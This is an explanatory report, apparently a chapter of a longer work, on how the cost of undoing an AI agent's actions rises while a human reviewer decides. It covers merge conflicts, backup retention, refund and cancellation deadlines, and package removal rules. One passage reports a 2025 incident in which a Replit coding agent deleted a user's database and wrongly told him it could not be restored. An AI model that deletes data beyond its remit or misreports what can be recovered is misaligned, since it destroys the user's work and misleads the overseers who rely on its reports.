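Even the small effect of duration may be partly an effect of activity. Dias and colleagues did not put duration and number of commits in the same model because the two are closely correlated (0.75). The models with duration instead control for the number of developers and either the changed files or the changed lines. In both languages, the duration ratio is smaller in the model with changed files, which predict conflicts better than changed lines do. Adding the timing measures also improved the models little, raising the share of deviance explained (a measure of fit) by at most 0.2 percentage points in Ruby and 1.1 in Python.

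The paper reports no effect of conclusion delay on conflicts, but in two of the three Python models the ratio for delay is significantly below 1. A ratio of 0.85 suggests that idle time protects against conflicts, but both models also include duration, which changes what the ratio measures. Two branches that each ran for 10 days have a duration of 10 and a delay of 0, while branches that ran for 5 and 20 days have the same duration but a delay of 15. At equal duration, a longer delay therefore means that the two branches were active together for less time, which would explain fewer conflicts. In the Python model without duration, the ratio is 0.98 and not significant.

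With the amount of work held constant, Dias and colleagues found no sign that idle time makes conflicts more likely. Their explanation is that larger and longer contributions change more of the program's text, which makes an overlap more likely, while a finished branch that sits idle changes nothing more. But the amount of work isn't constant during a real wait, since other developers commit more in two weeks than in two hours. In these models, the variables for commits and changed files capture that effect, and they have some of the largest ratios in the table. The result supports the view that waiting matters because of what others do in the meantime, but it isn't evidence that a long wait is safe in a busy project.

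### Merges that left no record

The data include only merges made with Git's ordinary merge command. Many teams instead use a rebase, which reapplies a branch's commits on top of the latest main version, or a squash, which combines them into one commit. Conflicts during a rebase or squash leave no public record. Dias and colleagues know of no reason the missing conflicts would differ from the ones they analyzed.

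Leßenich, Siegmund and colleagues suggest one possible reason in *Indicators for Merge Conflicts in the Wild*. The worst merges may be missing from the data because developers gave up on them or rewrote the code. If people abandon long-idle branches more often than fresh ones, the idle branches that do get merged are the easy cases, and the estimated effect of idle time is too low. This bias matters more for undoing than for merging, because a developer can give up on a branch that is too hard to merge, but someone who needs to remove a harmful change from the main version has to resolve the conflicts however bad they are.

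Frequent merging can also make long waits look short. If a developer merges the main version into a branch every Friday, the base moves forward each time, so a branch that lasts three months appears in the data as a series of branches about a week old. Dias and colleagues recommend frequent merges for long-lived branches. Such merges have no equivalent for a change already in the main version, where later edits accumulate on top of it.

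### Why developers blame long-lived branches

In *Understanding and Analyzing Factors that Affect Merge Conflicts*, Ribeiro, Costa and dos Santos (2022) asked 109 Brazilian developers to tick causes of conflicts on a list. Of these developers, 69.7% ticked how long a branch stays isolated, making it the most popular choice. Only 22.0% ticked the number of commits, which was one of the strongest predictors in the merges that Dias and colleagues replayed.

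The two findings are compatible if developers use "time" as shorthand for what happens during it. One respondent wrote that a longer gap between creating a branch and merging it usually means that more files have changed. Someone who finds a three-week-old branch full of conflicts will naturally blame its age, which is more obvious than the two hundred commits made in that time. Ribeiro and colleagues also summarize an analysis of 182,273 merges by Menezes and colleagues (2020), who found that timing had a small influence on conflicts, while the numbers of commits, committers and changed files in the incoming branch had a large one.

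*Indicators for Merge Conflicts in the Wild*, by Leßenich and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with this. They surveyed 41 developers, drew seven hypotheses from the answers and tested them on Java projects. Their manuscript reports 21,488 merges from 163 projects, but the project website gives 32,579 merges from 155. None of the proposed indicators, including the number of commits and the amount of changed code, predicted the number of conflicts well. This might suggest that activity matters no more than time does.

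Leßenich and colleagues rejected any indicator whose correlation with the number of conflicts was below 0.6, and theirs ranged from 0.13 to 0.43. But about 94% of the merges in the manuscript had no conflict in Java code. With so many ties, an indicator that took a different value for every merge could reach a rank correlation of only about 0.42, even if it ordered the merges perfectly. Repeated values in the indicator raise this ceiling, but 0.6 was still a very demanding threshold, so missing it is weak evidence against an indicator. The study also doesn't settle whether elapsed time matters, because the researchers didn't test branch age, although they had suspected that older branches conflict more. The closest indicator they tested was the number of commits in the last week or two before the merge, which had the weakest correlations of all.

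Their unusual cases show that activity is also a crude predictor of conflicts. In one merge with only six commits, both branches had renamed the same variables differently, which produced 54 conflicts. In another, both branches had changed the same 927 files without conflict because each had independently converted tabs to spaces. A conflict requires two different edits to the same place. More activity makes that more likely, but so does a single edit to a line that everyone needs to change.

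### The time it takes to resolve a conflict

A merge conflict can be quick to resolve. Vale, Hunsen and colleagues, in *Challenges of Resolving Merge Conflicts*, cite an earlier observation of seven developers who resolved ten conflicts, taking between 40 seconds and 36.5 minutes on each. In Ribeiro and colleagues' survey, about four in five developers said they usually resolve a conflict in less than a day. Undoing a single overlapping edit therefore often takes a few minutes of someone's attention, plus the time to find out who needs to look at it.

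Vale and colleagues analyzed about 81,000 merges in 66 projects to find out what slows conflict resolution. Measures of the merge as a whole, such as the number of changed lines, correlated more strongly with resolution time than measures of the conflict itself. One likely reason, which they found by reading individual cases, is that the conflicting lines often depend on other code that merged without trouble, and the developer has to understand both. If that carries over to reverts, an old change in a busy project would be slow to undo even when only one line conflicts, because so much of the surrounding code is new.

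Their measure of time includes idle time, because it runs from the last commit on either branch to the merge. An hour of work that starts after a three-day weekend therefore counts as more than three days. The 140 developers in their follow-up survey said that they usually resolve conflicts as soon as they occur, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Vale and colleagues did not test the age of the branch as a factor, so their results don't show whether old conflicts take longer to resolve than new ones of the same size.

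### Conflicts between agents' changes

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, tested 107,026 agent pull requests that had not merged and found conflicts with the main version in 27.67% of them. The rate rose from about 10% for requests that changed around two lines to nearly 30% at 25 lines and 32 to 33% between 46 and 185 lines, then fell slightly for larger requests. The typical conflicting request had conflicts in two files.

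These are all requests that people refused, withdrew or hadn't yet answered, so a higher conflict rate than in ordinary merges is unsurprising. Ogenrwot and Businge tested closed requests against a reconstruction of the main version on the closing date, and open requests against the current version. An unanswered request therefore had more time to develop conflicts than one that closed after an hour, but they did not compare open requests with closed ones or analyze conflicts by age. Their data include timestamps, so someone could compare requests of similar size in the same project after one day and after thirty, and count how many other changes had merged in between. That would separate the effects of time and activity better than any of the studies above.

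Xu and colleagues looked at conflicts between agents' requests instead. In the AIDev collection, they found that 79.4% of the agent requests were open at the same time as another one in the same project. They then tried to merge one such pair from each of 747 projects, and could test 716 of the pairs:

| Pair of requests | Pairs tested | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the same agent | 601 | 19.8% |
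| From two different agents | 115 | 41.7% |

The difference may be due to the projects rather than the agents. Different agents had overlapping requests in only 122 of the 2,807 projects, and Xu and colleagues did not adjust for project activity or request size. The figure for same-agent pairs is more useful because they make up 99.5% of all overlapping pairs. About two-fifths of the individual conflicts involved a whole file, because one request had deleted a file that the other had edited or both had added different versions of the same file.

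Xu and colleagues did not analyze age either. They counted unanswered requests as open until data collection ended, so slow answers contribute to the 79.4%. The share of overlapping requests also rose with the number of agent requests in a project, from about 53% in projects with fewer than six to about 90% in those with more than a hundred. Much of this increase is arithmetic, since a request is more likely to overlap with another when a project has more of them.

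### How parallel agents make each day count for more

Suppose only activity matters, other people and agents merge λ changes a day, and each change independently has a probability q of touching the same lines as the pending change. The probability that at least one later change blocks a clean revert after t days is then 1 − (1 − q)^(λt). Time affects this probability only through λt, the number of changes merged during the wait. The table uses an invented value of 1% for q.

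| Days waited | 2 changes a day | 20 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 7 | 13% | 76% |
| 14 | 25% | 94% |
| 30 | 45% | 99.8% |

One day in the busy project carries the same risk as ten days in the quiet one. If nobody else changes anything, λ is zero and the risk stays at zero however long the wait lasts. If a team lets twenty agents work on a project where two developers used to work, its old habit of answering within a week may therefore become much riskier.

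For agents, q could be well above 1%. Xu and colleagues' rate of 19.8% applies to pairs of whole requests, and at that rate three later requests would block a revert almost half the time. That estimate is probably too high for most changes, because conflicts cluster in certain files. Nearly every feature may need to edit a central settings file, while no other change touches a particular help page. In the Ruby projects that Dias and colleagues studied, the odds of a conflict were about four to six times as high when both branches had changed files belonging to the same feature. Agents working in parallel on related tasks are likely to do that often, especially if they have no information about each other's unfinished work.

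More agents can also lengthen the wait. At the software company that wanted to double its output with AI, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many requests. If λ doubles and overloaded reviewers take twice as long to answer, four times as many changes merge during each wait. In the table's quiet project, four changes a day and a wait of two weeks instead of one would raise the chance of a blocked revert from 13% to 43%.

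## Backups and saved copies that expire

Git keeps the earlier version of the code, so if nobody else touches a project, a revert works as well after a month as on the first day. Most databases and file stores keep earlier versions only for a limited time. Once the earlier version is gone, rollback is no longer possible, and someone has to rebuild the earlier state from other sources or accept that it is lost. The loss of that version is an undo deadline, a moment after which a given way of undoing a change is no longer available or takes more work.

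In an example from Oracle, a user raises a salary from 1,000 to 1,100, and the database stores the old value, 1,000, in its undo data. That record hardly matters for one salary, because the employee knows what she used to earn, but it matters a great deal if an agent has overwritten ten thousand values that nobody remembers.

While an agent waits for approval, the record needed for an undo can reach its age limit, new entries can overwrite it, or it can survive in a form that nobody can use.

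### Retention periods

Cloud databases usually offer point-in-time recovery, which restores the database to its state at any chosen moment in the last few days. The system loads a full copy made before that moment, then replays a log of later changes up to that moment. Microsoft's Azure SQL Database, for example, usually makes a full backup every week and a log backup about every ten minutes, and deletes them once they are no longer needed to cover the retention period. Providers keep deleted files and code for a set number of days, then destroy them.

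The periods below come from Microsoft's page on automated backups, AWS's *Backup retention period*, Google Cloud's *Configure point-in-time recovery (PITR)* and its page on soft deletion, Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*, and GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*.

| Provider | What it keeps | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure SQL Database, point-in-time recovery | 7 days | 35 days (7 on the Basic tier) |
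| AWS | Amazon RDS databases, automated backups | 7 days, or 1 day if created by API or command line | 35 days |
| Google Cloud | Cloud SQL Enterprise, point-in-time recovery | 7 days | 7 days |
| Google Cloud | Cloud SQL Enterprise Plus, point-in-time recovery | 14 days | 35 days |
| Google Cloud | Cloud Storage, deleted or overwritten objects | 7 days | 90 days |
| Google | Files in the Drive trash | 30 days | 30 days, then 25 more for an administrator |
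| GitHub | Deleted repositories | 90 days | 90 days |

Agents are likely to get the least protective of these defaults. An agent that sets up a database will probably use the API or the command line instead of the web console. For databases created that way, AWS keeps backups for one day instead of seven, and Cloud SQL Enterprise leaves point-in-time recovery off until someone turns it on.

The periods also apply only if the agent deleted an item and not the container around it. If someone deletes a whole Google Cloud project, soft deletion can't bring back anything inside. Deleting an Azure database server also deletes its databases, which can then be recovered only if the owner had set up separate long-term backups.

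Most waits for code review would end well within these periods, but the slowest tenth of merged requests in vLLM took longer than any database default in the table. Code changes don't depend on these backups, but approvals of database changes could plausibly take as long. The retention period also starts when the agent makes the change, which may be before it asks for approval. If an agent rewrites a table on Monday and asks for approval on Wednesday, a seven-day backup expires the following Monday, two days before the request would reach Cloudflare's seven-day timeout.

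### A refusal on day 8

Suppose an agent rewrites ten thousand addresses in a live customer database at noon on day 0, then asks for approval. The company can restore the database to any moment in the last seven days. The reviewer is on leave and rejects the change at noon on day 8.

If the answer had come on day 6, the company could still have restored the database from as far back as day −1. An administrator would have restored it to its state a minute before the agent's change. Azure puts the restored version in a new database beside the live one, so the administrator could have copied the old addresses across without erasing anyone's later work. Say the whole job takes two hours.

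By day 8 the earliest available moment is noon on day 1, and every version the company can restore contains the agent's addresses. Staff have to recover the old ones from invoices and old exports, or by asking customers. At three minutes per address, that is 500 hours of work, and some addresses will probably never turn up. Leaving out everything else that happens during the wait, the undo cost is:

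- C(t) = 2 hours for waits of up to 7 days
- C(t) = 500 hours for longer waits

Undoing the agent's work takes 2 hours if the refusal arrives on day 2 or day 6, but 500 hours if it arrives on day 8. The average undo time therefore depends almost entirely on the late refusals. If a share p of refusals arrive after the seventh day, the average is 2 + 498p hours. With p at 5%, that is about 27 hours, even though 95% of refusals require only 2 hours of undo work.

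Of all the mechanisms that raise undo cost inside a company's own systems, this one is most clearly driven by the clock. Nobody has to read the addresses or edit anything, and an idle database loses its day-0 state at the same moment as a busy one. The evidence is also of a different kind from the merge studies, which estimated probabilities from past projects. Here, the provider publishes the rule and applies it to every customer. (AWS makes one exception, in that time during which a database is stopped doesn't count towards its retention period.)

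The work needed to undo a change jumps when the backup expires, and the size of the jump depends on whether the old values exist anywhere else. In the purchasing example, the manager knows that the price used to be €40, so losing the backup doesn't make it harder to correct. If the agent had saved the ten thousand old addresses in its own log, undoing the change after a refusal on day 8 would still take about two hours.

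In some systems, undoing an action gets harder in several smaller jumps instead of a single large one. A user can restore a deleted file from the Google Drive trash for 30 days. For the next 25 days, only an administrator can recover it. According to Google, the administrator can't restore a single file, only everything the user deleted within a range of dates. This can take several days if there is a lot of data, and the user then has to share the file again with everyone who had access. Google purges the file after day 55.

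Azure can also keep weekly full backups for up to ten years, though this option is off by default. Such a backup restores the database only to the moment it was made. If that was four days before the agent's change, the restored database will lack any corrections customers made in those four days.

### Logs that new entries overwrite

A log of limited size covers less time when traffic is heavier. If it can hold S gigabytes and the system writes v gigabytes a day, it reaches back S/v days. A 100-gigabyte log reaches back ten days at 10 gigabytes a day, but only two if new agents push the rate to 50. An agent that keeps working while it waits for approval may overwrite the record of its own pending change.

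Oracle's database is similar. According to Oracle's *Managing Undo*, a database with a fixed amount of space for undo data adjusts the retention period to the load, so heavy traffic shortens it. In the guide's sample output, the period is about 3.4 hours at one point and about 24 hours three days later. Administrators can set a minimum, but it has no effect if the space is fixed. If the space can grow, the database may still overwrite undo data before the minimum has passed once the space reaches its maximum size. The guide's example of a minimum is 1,800 seconds (30 minutes), and a reviewer on a lunch break could easily take longer than that to respond.

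This short-lived log is often the easiest way to undo a change. In another of Oracle's examples, an administrator notices at 12:30 that an employee's row has disappeared, looks up the table as it was at 9:30, and puts that row back without restoring a backup or changing the rest of the table. If the log no longer reaches back to 9:30, the administrator has to recover the row from a backup, which is slower and can erase later work if done carelessly.

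Oracle's customers can turn on a retention guarantee, which stops the database from overwriting undo data before the retention period ends. But when the undo space runs out, new transactions fail. The company can then still undo the agent's change, but its staff may be unable to save their own work.

MongoDB uses a comparable log to keep servers synchronized rather than to undo changes. A server that has lost its connection can catch up from the log only if it reconnects within the oplog window, which is the time between the log's oldest and newest entries. Here too, a busy period can leave less time to recover.

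According to Google's *Check activity & file versions*, a version of a PDF, image or other file not in Google's own formats may disappear from Google Drive after 30 days or once there are 100 newer versions. Someone who uploads a new version every week will reach the 30-day limit first, but an agent that uploads one every ten minutes will create 100 newer versions in less than 17 hours.

### Backups that nobody can use

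A backup can become useless well before its retention period ends. The cause is often ordinary maintenance by someone who doesn't know that a decision is pending.

One cause is a change to the structure of the data. Oracle has a command that returns a whole table to an earlier moment, but *FLASHBACK TABLE* lists many operations that the command can't go back past, including modifying or dropping a column and changing a column's encryption key. If a developer drops an unused column from the customer table on day 3, the command can no longer recover the table's state from before that day, even though the column had nothing to do with the addresses. Other backups may still contain the earlier addresses.

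Losing an encryption key is worse. AWS warns that an encrypted database can't be recovered if its key has been deleted or lost. To prevent accidents, AWS (2015) introduced a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, during which the owner can cancel the deletion. Suppose a company moves its database to a new key on day 2 of an approval wait and schedules the old key for deletion seven days later. From day 9, nobody can read the backups made under the old key, even if the company had paid to keep them for 35 days.

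Lost access rights are easier to repair, provided someone with enough authority is available. AWS notes that restoring a database snapshot fails if the user lacks permission to use its encryption key. On Google's storage service, a deleted file may outlast the folder that granted access to it. Google Cloud explains that the user may then have to recreate the access rules before restoring the file. If the file expires in a day, that delay could be too long.

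A restore can also destroy the records needed for a second attempt. Google Cloud warns that restoring an existing Cloud SQL database from a backup deletes the archived logs that point-in-time recovery relies on. An administrator who picks the wrong backup in a hurry may then be unable to return the database to the precise moment before the agent's change.

### Pinning a copy until the decision

The obvious remedy is to pin a copy, exempting it from automatic deletion until the reviewer answers. Many systems already allow this. Drive has a "Keep forever" option for file versions. Google Cloud promises in *Protect your Cloud SQL data with retention settings* to keep on-demand backups for as long as the customer needs them. On GitHub's self-hosted Enterprise Server, a legal hold keeps a deleted repository from being purged after 90 days, according to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*.

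Pinning the copy before the agent acts is safest, because changing the retention period afterwards may have no effect. If an agent deletes a file from a Google storage bucket with a seven-day retention period, the file keeps that period even if someone raises the bucket's period to 90 days on day 1. Azure customers can't change the retention period of a deleted database either.

A pinned copy costs money to store. Azure includes backup storage up to the maximum size of the database and charges for the rest, so a customer with 4 terabytes of provisioned storage and 5.8 terabytes of backups pays for 1.8 terabytes. At a hypothetical price of €0.10 per gigabyte per month, a 500-gigabyte copy costs €50 a month, which is trivial next to the cost of 500 hours of staff time. Keeping one such copy for each of a hundred pending changes would cost €5,000 a month. A customer may reach a quota before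 exhausting the budget, since AWS allows 100 manual snapshots per region.

An agent usually needs to save only the values it is about to overwrite, not the whole database. Ten thousand addresses at 100 bytes each take up one megabyte, so keeping them costs almost nothing. This works only if the agent knows exactly what it will change. That is true of an address update but perhaps not of a script it has just downloaded, in which case a full copy is safer.

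Privacy law also limits how long the company can keep a copy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organizations from keeping personal data in identifiable form longer than its purpose requires. It sets no fixed number of days, but a copy with a stated reason and an end date is easier to justify than a forgotten one. If a customer asks on day 4 for her data to be deleted, her old address is still in the pinned copy. The company may have to remove it there too, or at least make sure that a later restore doesn't bring it back. A pin that lasts until the decision therefore also needs an expiry date, in case the decision never comes.

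### Checking what can still be restored

An agent may be wrong about what can be undone. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, and told him it was impossible to restore. The deletion was later reversed. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson says that the agent had "hallucinated" the answer and that the company has since made it search Replit's documentation first. A reviewer who believes such a claim might let a usable backup expire.

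Retention periods change, and a language model may have learned an old one. Microsoft's *Default backup retention period for DTU-based Azure SQL databases is changing soon* (2019) announced a cut from 35 days to 7 for one class of new databases, while existing ones kept their longer period. Google (2020) introduced a 30-day limit on Drive trash that October. Even correct documentation gives only the default, which a colleague may have changed. The reviewer or the approval software should look up the earliest point to which the database can be restored and, for an important change, test a restore to a separate copy before the backup expires.

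## Refund, recall and cancellation deadlines set by others

A company can keep its own backup until the reviewer answers, but it can't make a bank, shop or hotel extend a cancellation window. If an agent's pending change involves an outside party, that party's rules largely determine how long the company can undo it and at what price. The time limit usually runs from the payment, order or delivery, even if the reviewer is still deciding.

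### Bank transfers

Suppose an agent pays a €900 invoice by ordinary euro transfer and then asks the finance manager to confirm the payment. The European Payments Council, which writes the rules for euro transfers, gives banks ten banking business days to recall a payment that they sent twice or sent because of a technical fault. A manager's refusal doesn't qualify for this kind of recall. The payer can ask for the money back for up to 13 months, but generally needs the recipient's consent. Asking takes about as much effort in the tenth month as on the first day, but success becomes less likely because it depends mostly on whether the recipient is willing to return the money and still has it.

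The payment method can matter more than the speed of the answer. If the supplier had collected the €900 by direct debit under the basic European scheme, the payer could have reclaimed it within eight weeks without giving a reason. A separate scheme for payments between businesses doesn't offer this refund.

Under US rules, a consumer who sends money abroad can cancel for a full refund within 30 minutes of paying, provided the recipient hasn't collected the money and it hasn't reached the recipient's account. A reviewer who takes two hours will always miss that deadline, and one who takes ten minutes may be too late if the recipient gets the money quickly.

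### Consumer purchases

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from delivery. If an agent orders a desk on 1 March and the shop delivers it on 6 March, the buyer has until the end of 20 March to withdraw.

Suppose return shipping costs €30 and the desk would sell second-hand for €350. The undo cost is €30 if the buyer rejects the purchase on 12 March. By 25 March it is €250, unless the shop's policy is more generous than the law. As with an expired backup, the cost jumps on a known date. The shop can also deduct money if the buyer has handled the desk more than necessary to inspect it.

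The directive has exceptions, including made-to-measure goods and hotel rooms for specific dates. It also protects only consumers, so if an agent buys the same desk for a company, the seller sets the return terms and may not accept returns at all.

If nobody answers before a right like this lapses, the agent's principal, the person or company for whom the agent acts, is committed by default. A free trial is perhaps the clearest example. An agent signs up for a 14-day software trial and asks whether to keep the software. Nobody answers, so on day 15 the supplier charges the company for a full year, even though nobody decided to buy it.

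### Holds that lapse

Other deadlines undo an action automatically when they pass. When a shop authorizes a card payment, the customer's bank sets the amount aside, but no money moves until the shop claims it. If the shop doesn't claim it in time, the authorization expires. The time limit depends on the card network and the type of business. It is typically about a week for an online purchase and longer for hotels and car hire.

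Suppose a shop's agent authorizes €300 on a customer's card and asks a manager whether to accept the order. If the manager refuses on day 2, the agent has to release the hold. If the manager refuses on day 10, the hold has probably expired, so C(t) has fallen to zero by itself. By then, approval is harder to carry out than refusal. It has a delay cost because the agent needs a new authorization, which the bank may decline. The customer also couldn't spend the €300 elsewhere during the hold, and no later action makes up for that.

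The same request can belong to either group. "I have reserved a room" could mean that the hotel will release the room after 48 hours unless someone confirms, or that it will charge for the first night unless someone cancels by Friday. Ignoring the request amounts to a refusal only in the first case, so a reviewer who assumes it always does could incur the charge.

### Removing a published package

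Programmers download packages of ready-made code from public registries. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, and the one for Rust is crates.io, where packages are called crates. If an agent publishes a package and its reviewer then rejects it, the registry's rules determine whether the owner can still remove it. These rules are unusually explicit about elapsed time and other people's use of the package.

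Under npm's current policy, an owner can remove a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the public registry depends on it. After 72 hours, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have only one owner.

On crates.io, the owner can delete a crate within 72 hours, even if other crates already depend on it. After that, the crate can be deleted only if it has a single owner, no dependents on crates.io and few downloads. Bieniek (2025), in *crates.io*, puts the limit at 500 downloads for each month since publication. A copy of the registry's technical documentation in docs.rs' *docs-mcp 0.1.0*, which appears to be more recent, puts it at 1,000.

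*PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed a simpler rule for PyPI, the main Python package registry, which at the time let owners delete anything at any point. The rule would have allowed deletion only within 72 hours of upload, except for pre-release versions. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025 because the Python project's formal proposal process did not seem the right place to set PyPI's policies.

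The table shows how the three rules apply to a package that its owner wants to remove. "No" means the owner can't remove it without help from the registry's staff.

| Package at the time of refusal | npm | crates.io | PyPI, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours old, no dependents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 hours old, one dependent | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 days old, no dependents, 50 downloads, one owner | Yes | Yes | No |
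| 5 days old, no dependents, 50 downloads, two owners | No | No | No |
| 5 days old, one dependent | No | No | No |

npm and crates.io never rule out removing a package because of its age alone. A package that nobody uses can still be removed after five years if it has a single owner. The 72-hour mark only determines which other conditions apply. This fits the evidence from merging code, where the work others did mattered far more than the number of days that passed.

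npm (2020) explained the reasons for its conditions when it introduced the later set. It requires zero dependents because removing a package breaks everything built on it. The single-owner condition is a precaution, since no person checks the removal. For the download limit, npm says only that 300 a week has proved a safe threshold for automatic removal. The rules grew out of a decision tree that its support staff had developed over years of handling removal requests by hand. They are therefore about as close as any published rule comes to a summary of experience with late undos, though npm gives no figures on how much damage such removals did.

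Bieniek gives similar reasons for crates.io, namely to prevent abuse and to protect widely used crates from accidental deletion.

PyPI lacked such limits, and deletions there have broken other people's software. Woodruff and Challande describe how the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the package in July 2022 without realizing that this would remove every earlier release. Other projects broke, including the popular testing tool pytest, and PyPI's administrators had to restore the package by hand. In April 2023, the owners of codecov deleted it after a long period of warnings, but these appeared only in the logs of automated builds. Many users never saw them and found out when their builds failed.

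### Rules based on dependents and downloads

Woodruff and Challande object that a rule based on dependents lets anyone block a deletion by publishing something that depends on the package. This has happened at least twice on npm. In 2016, shortly after npm announced a stricter removal policy, some users published packages that depended on every other package in the registry. According to npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016), npm contacted the people responsible and removed these packages.

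*The package that broke npm (accidentally)*, written by one of the programmers involved, describes how a joke stopped owners from removing their npm packages at the end of 2023. The group wanted a package called "everything" that would install the whole registry, more than 2.5 million packages. Since npm allowed at most 800 dependencies per package, they split the list across 3,246 smaller packages. Each listed its dependencies with an asterisk, meaning any version, so npm treated every version of every package as in use and blocked its removal. The group asked for help at once, but it was the holiday season, and GitHub, which runs npm, did not reply until 2 January. It then began removing the group's packages. If a reviewer had refused a package on 31 December, its owner would have been unable to remove it for several days because of a dependency created by people who had never used it.

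PyPI also can't list a package's dependents without running code from strangers, because many Python packages work out their dependencies by running a program during installation.

Woodruff and Challande point out that a specialized package may have few downloads and still be critical, and that a package with few recent downloads may still keep older systems running. The Open Source Security Foundation's *package deletion policies* adds that anyone can inflate download counts, and advises registries to combine them with other criteria. An agent that downloads its own new package in every test run could accidentally push it past 300 downloads in a week and lose the right to remove it.

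A fixed time limit avoids these problems, but it doesn't take into account how many people use a package. The PyPI proposal would allow a package with thousands of users to be deleted after 71 hours but not an unused one after 73. The time limit is a rough proxy for use, based on the assumption that few people come to rely on a package in its first three days. An older example from npm suggests that this doesn't always hold. In that example, a maintainer releases a new version of a package that gets around two million downloads a month, or nearly 3,000 an hour. An hour later, the maintainer finds a serious security flaw and may still remove the version because it is less than 24 hours old.

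An owner who can no longer remove a package can still use a weaker form of compensation. On npm, the owner can deprecate the package, which leaves it available but shows a warning at each download. On crates.io, the owner can "yank" a version, which largely stops new projects from depending on it but lets projects that have already recorded that exact version keep downloading it.

An owner who removes a package from npm can't restore it or reuse the same version number, and after removing every version must wait 24 hours before publishing a new one. A hasty refusal can therefore be hard to correct too.

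Removing a package before the formal deadline does not remove the copies others have already made. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* warns that several thousand independent mirrors copy each public package within two or three seconds. If an agent publishes a password by mistake, the owner may have 72 hours to remove the package, but the password is public almost immediately, and the only useful response is to change it.

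### Messages and other effects without a deadline

Email has hardly any formal undo period. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds, after which Gmail can't retrieve it. Outlook can recall a delivered message, but only if the sender and recipient have mailboxes in the same organization. Few reviewers will answer within 30 seconds, so for mail to outsiders the realistic remedy is to send a correction.

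A correction works well if it arrives before the recipient reads or acts on the original. No rule sets that moment, but we can estimate the probability that it hasn't come yet. Suppose that in any short period a recipient who hasn't read the message has the same chance of opening it, at a rate of h per hour. After t hours, the probability that the message is still unread is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

Statisticians call S(t) a survival function because the same formula gives the share of patients still alive or machines still working after time t. They call the rate h the hazard.

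At an assumed reading rate of 0.1 an hour, the probability that a message is still unread after 24 hours is exp(−2.4), or about 9%. Half of messages have been read after just under seven hours. The last column of the table uses an assumed correction cost of zero before the recipient reads the message and €500 afterwards, for example because a customer holds the company to a discount offered by mistake.

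| Hours waited | Share still unread | Expected undo cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | €48 |
| 8 | 45% | €275 |
| 24 | 9% | €455 |
| 48 | 0.8% | €496 |

The expected cost rises fastest at the start. The first eight hours add €275, while the whole second day adds about €41. After two days, hurrying saves almost nothing. A reviewer can take six days without loss if a backup is kept for seven, but much of the damage from a message happens on the first day.

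The early hours matter even more when the message has more recipients. If twenty people receive it and read it independently, the probability that none has opened it is exp(−20ht), or 14% after one hour. A single reader can be enough to do the harm if the message contains a secret, but if it only gives the wrong meeting room, each person who sees the correction in time reduces the number who have to be found.

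The chance of a clean revert in the section on merging code falls in nearly the same way. There, the hazard is qλ, the expected number of overlapping changes per day.

A constant hazard is a simplification. If an agent emails an office at 6 p.m. on Friday, the formula predicts that only 0.2% of the messages will still be unread at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. In reality, most of them may be. A better calculation lets h vary, with a value near zero at night and at weekends, and adds it up over the wait:

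S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Some people read everything within minutes and others ignore their mail for a week, so the messages still unread after a day belong mainly to slow readers. The average hazard therefore falls over time, and more messages stay unread through a long wait than would at the constant rate. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and a company could replace it with its own data on how quickly customers open or answer its mail.

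### Undo contexts and the earliest deadline

One task can involve several of these deadlines, and an agent may not know all of them. For example, an agent might book a workshop through an event planner, who books a venue, which orders food from a caterer the agent doesn't know about. The caterer's cancellation deadline still limits how long the agent has to undo the whole booking.

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to pass this information along. It presents a design for a shell, a program that carries out commands on a computer, that would accept instructions in ordinary language. For future research, it proposes two additions to the interfaces through which programs call outside services. The first is an "undo stub", a routine on the service's side that the service's developer would write to reverse a call. Depending on the service, a call might be reversible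 only for a limited time, cancellable but not refundable, or not reversible at all.

The second addition is an "undo context" in each response, which would give the limits on undoing the call and the information needed to start the undo. A service that calls others would combine their undo contexts with its own, for instance by choosing the earliest deadline, and pass the result back. Gyawali and colleagues describe this as speculation about how services might develop, and they have not built or tested it.

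Suppose the workshop planner allows cancellation for 30 days, the venue for 5 days and the caterer for 72 hours, and all three are booked at noon on Monday.

1. The caterer returns its own limit of 72 hours to the venue.
2. The venue compares 72 hours with its own 5 days and returns 72 hours to the planner.
3. The planner compares 72 hours with its own 30 days and returns 72 hours to the agent.

The deadline for the whole chain is min(72 hours, 5 days, 30 days) = 72 hours, or noon on Thursday. Without the undo context, an agent that had read only the planner's terms would expect to have 30 days.

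A service has to convert the limits into dates before it compares them, because the calls may happen at different times. If the venue doesn't order the food until Thursday at noon, the caterer's 72 hours end on Sunday, while the venue's 5 days end on Saturday. The earliest deadline is Saturday, even though the caterer has the shortest limit. The planner would also have to send the agent an update, because the planner's Monday response could not have included the caterer's terms.

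After the earliest deadline, the company can no longer undo everything, but it may still be able to undo much of it. If the manager refuses on Friday, the company can't cancel the food, but it can still cancel the venue and the planner. If the food costs €200 and the venue €4,000, that saves most of the money. A single combined deadline doesn't show which parts can still be cancelled. It would also be useless if the planner emailed invitations to outside guests, because the deadline for the whole booking would then be 30 seconds at most. The agent would need the separate deadlines as well as the earliest one, along with the cost of missing each.

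Conditions that depend on other people are harder to pass to an agent than time limits, which are the proposal's example. An undo context for an npm package would also have to include "as long as no other public package depends on it", which can't be converted into a date. The agent could receive a 72-hour limit at noon and lose the right to remove the package at one o'clock because another package had started to depend on it, so it would have to check again during the wait.

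## When undoing costs more than leaving the change in place

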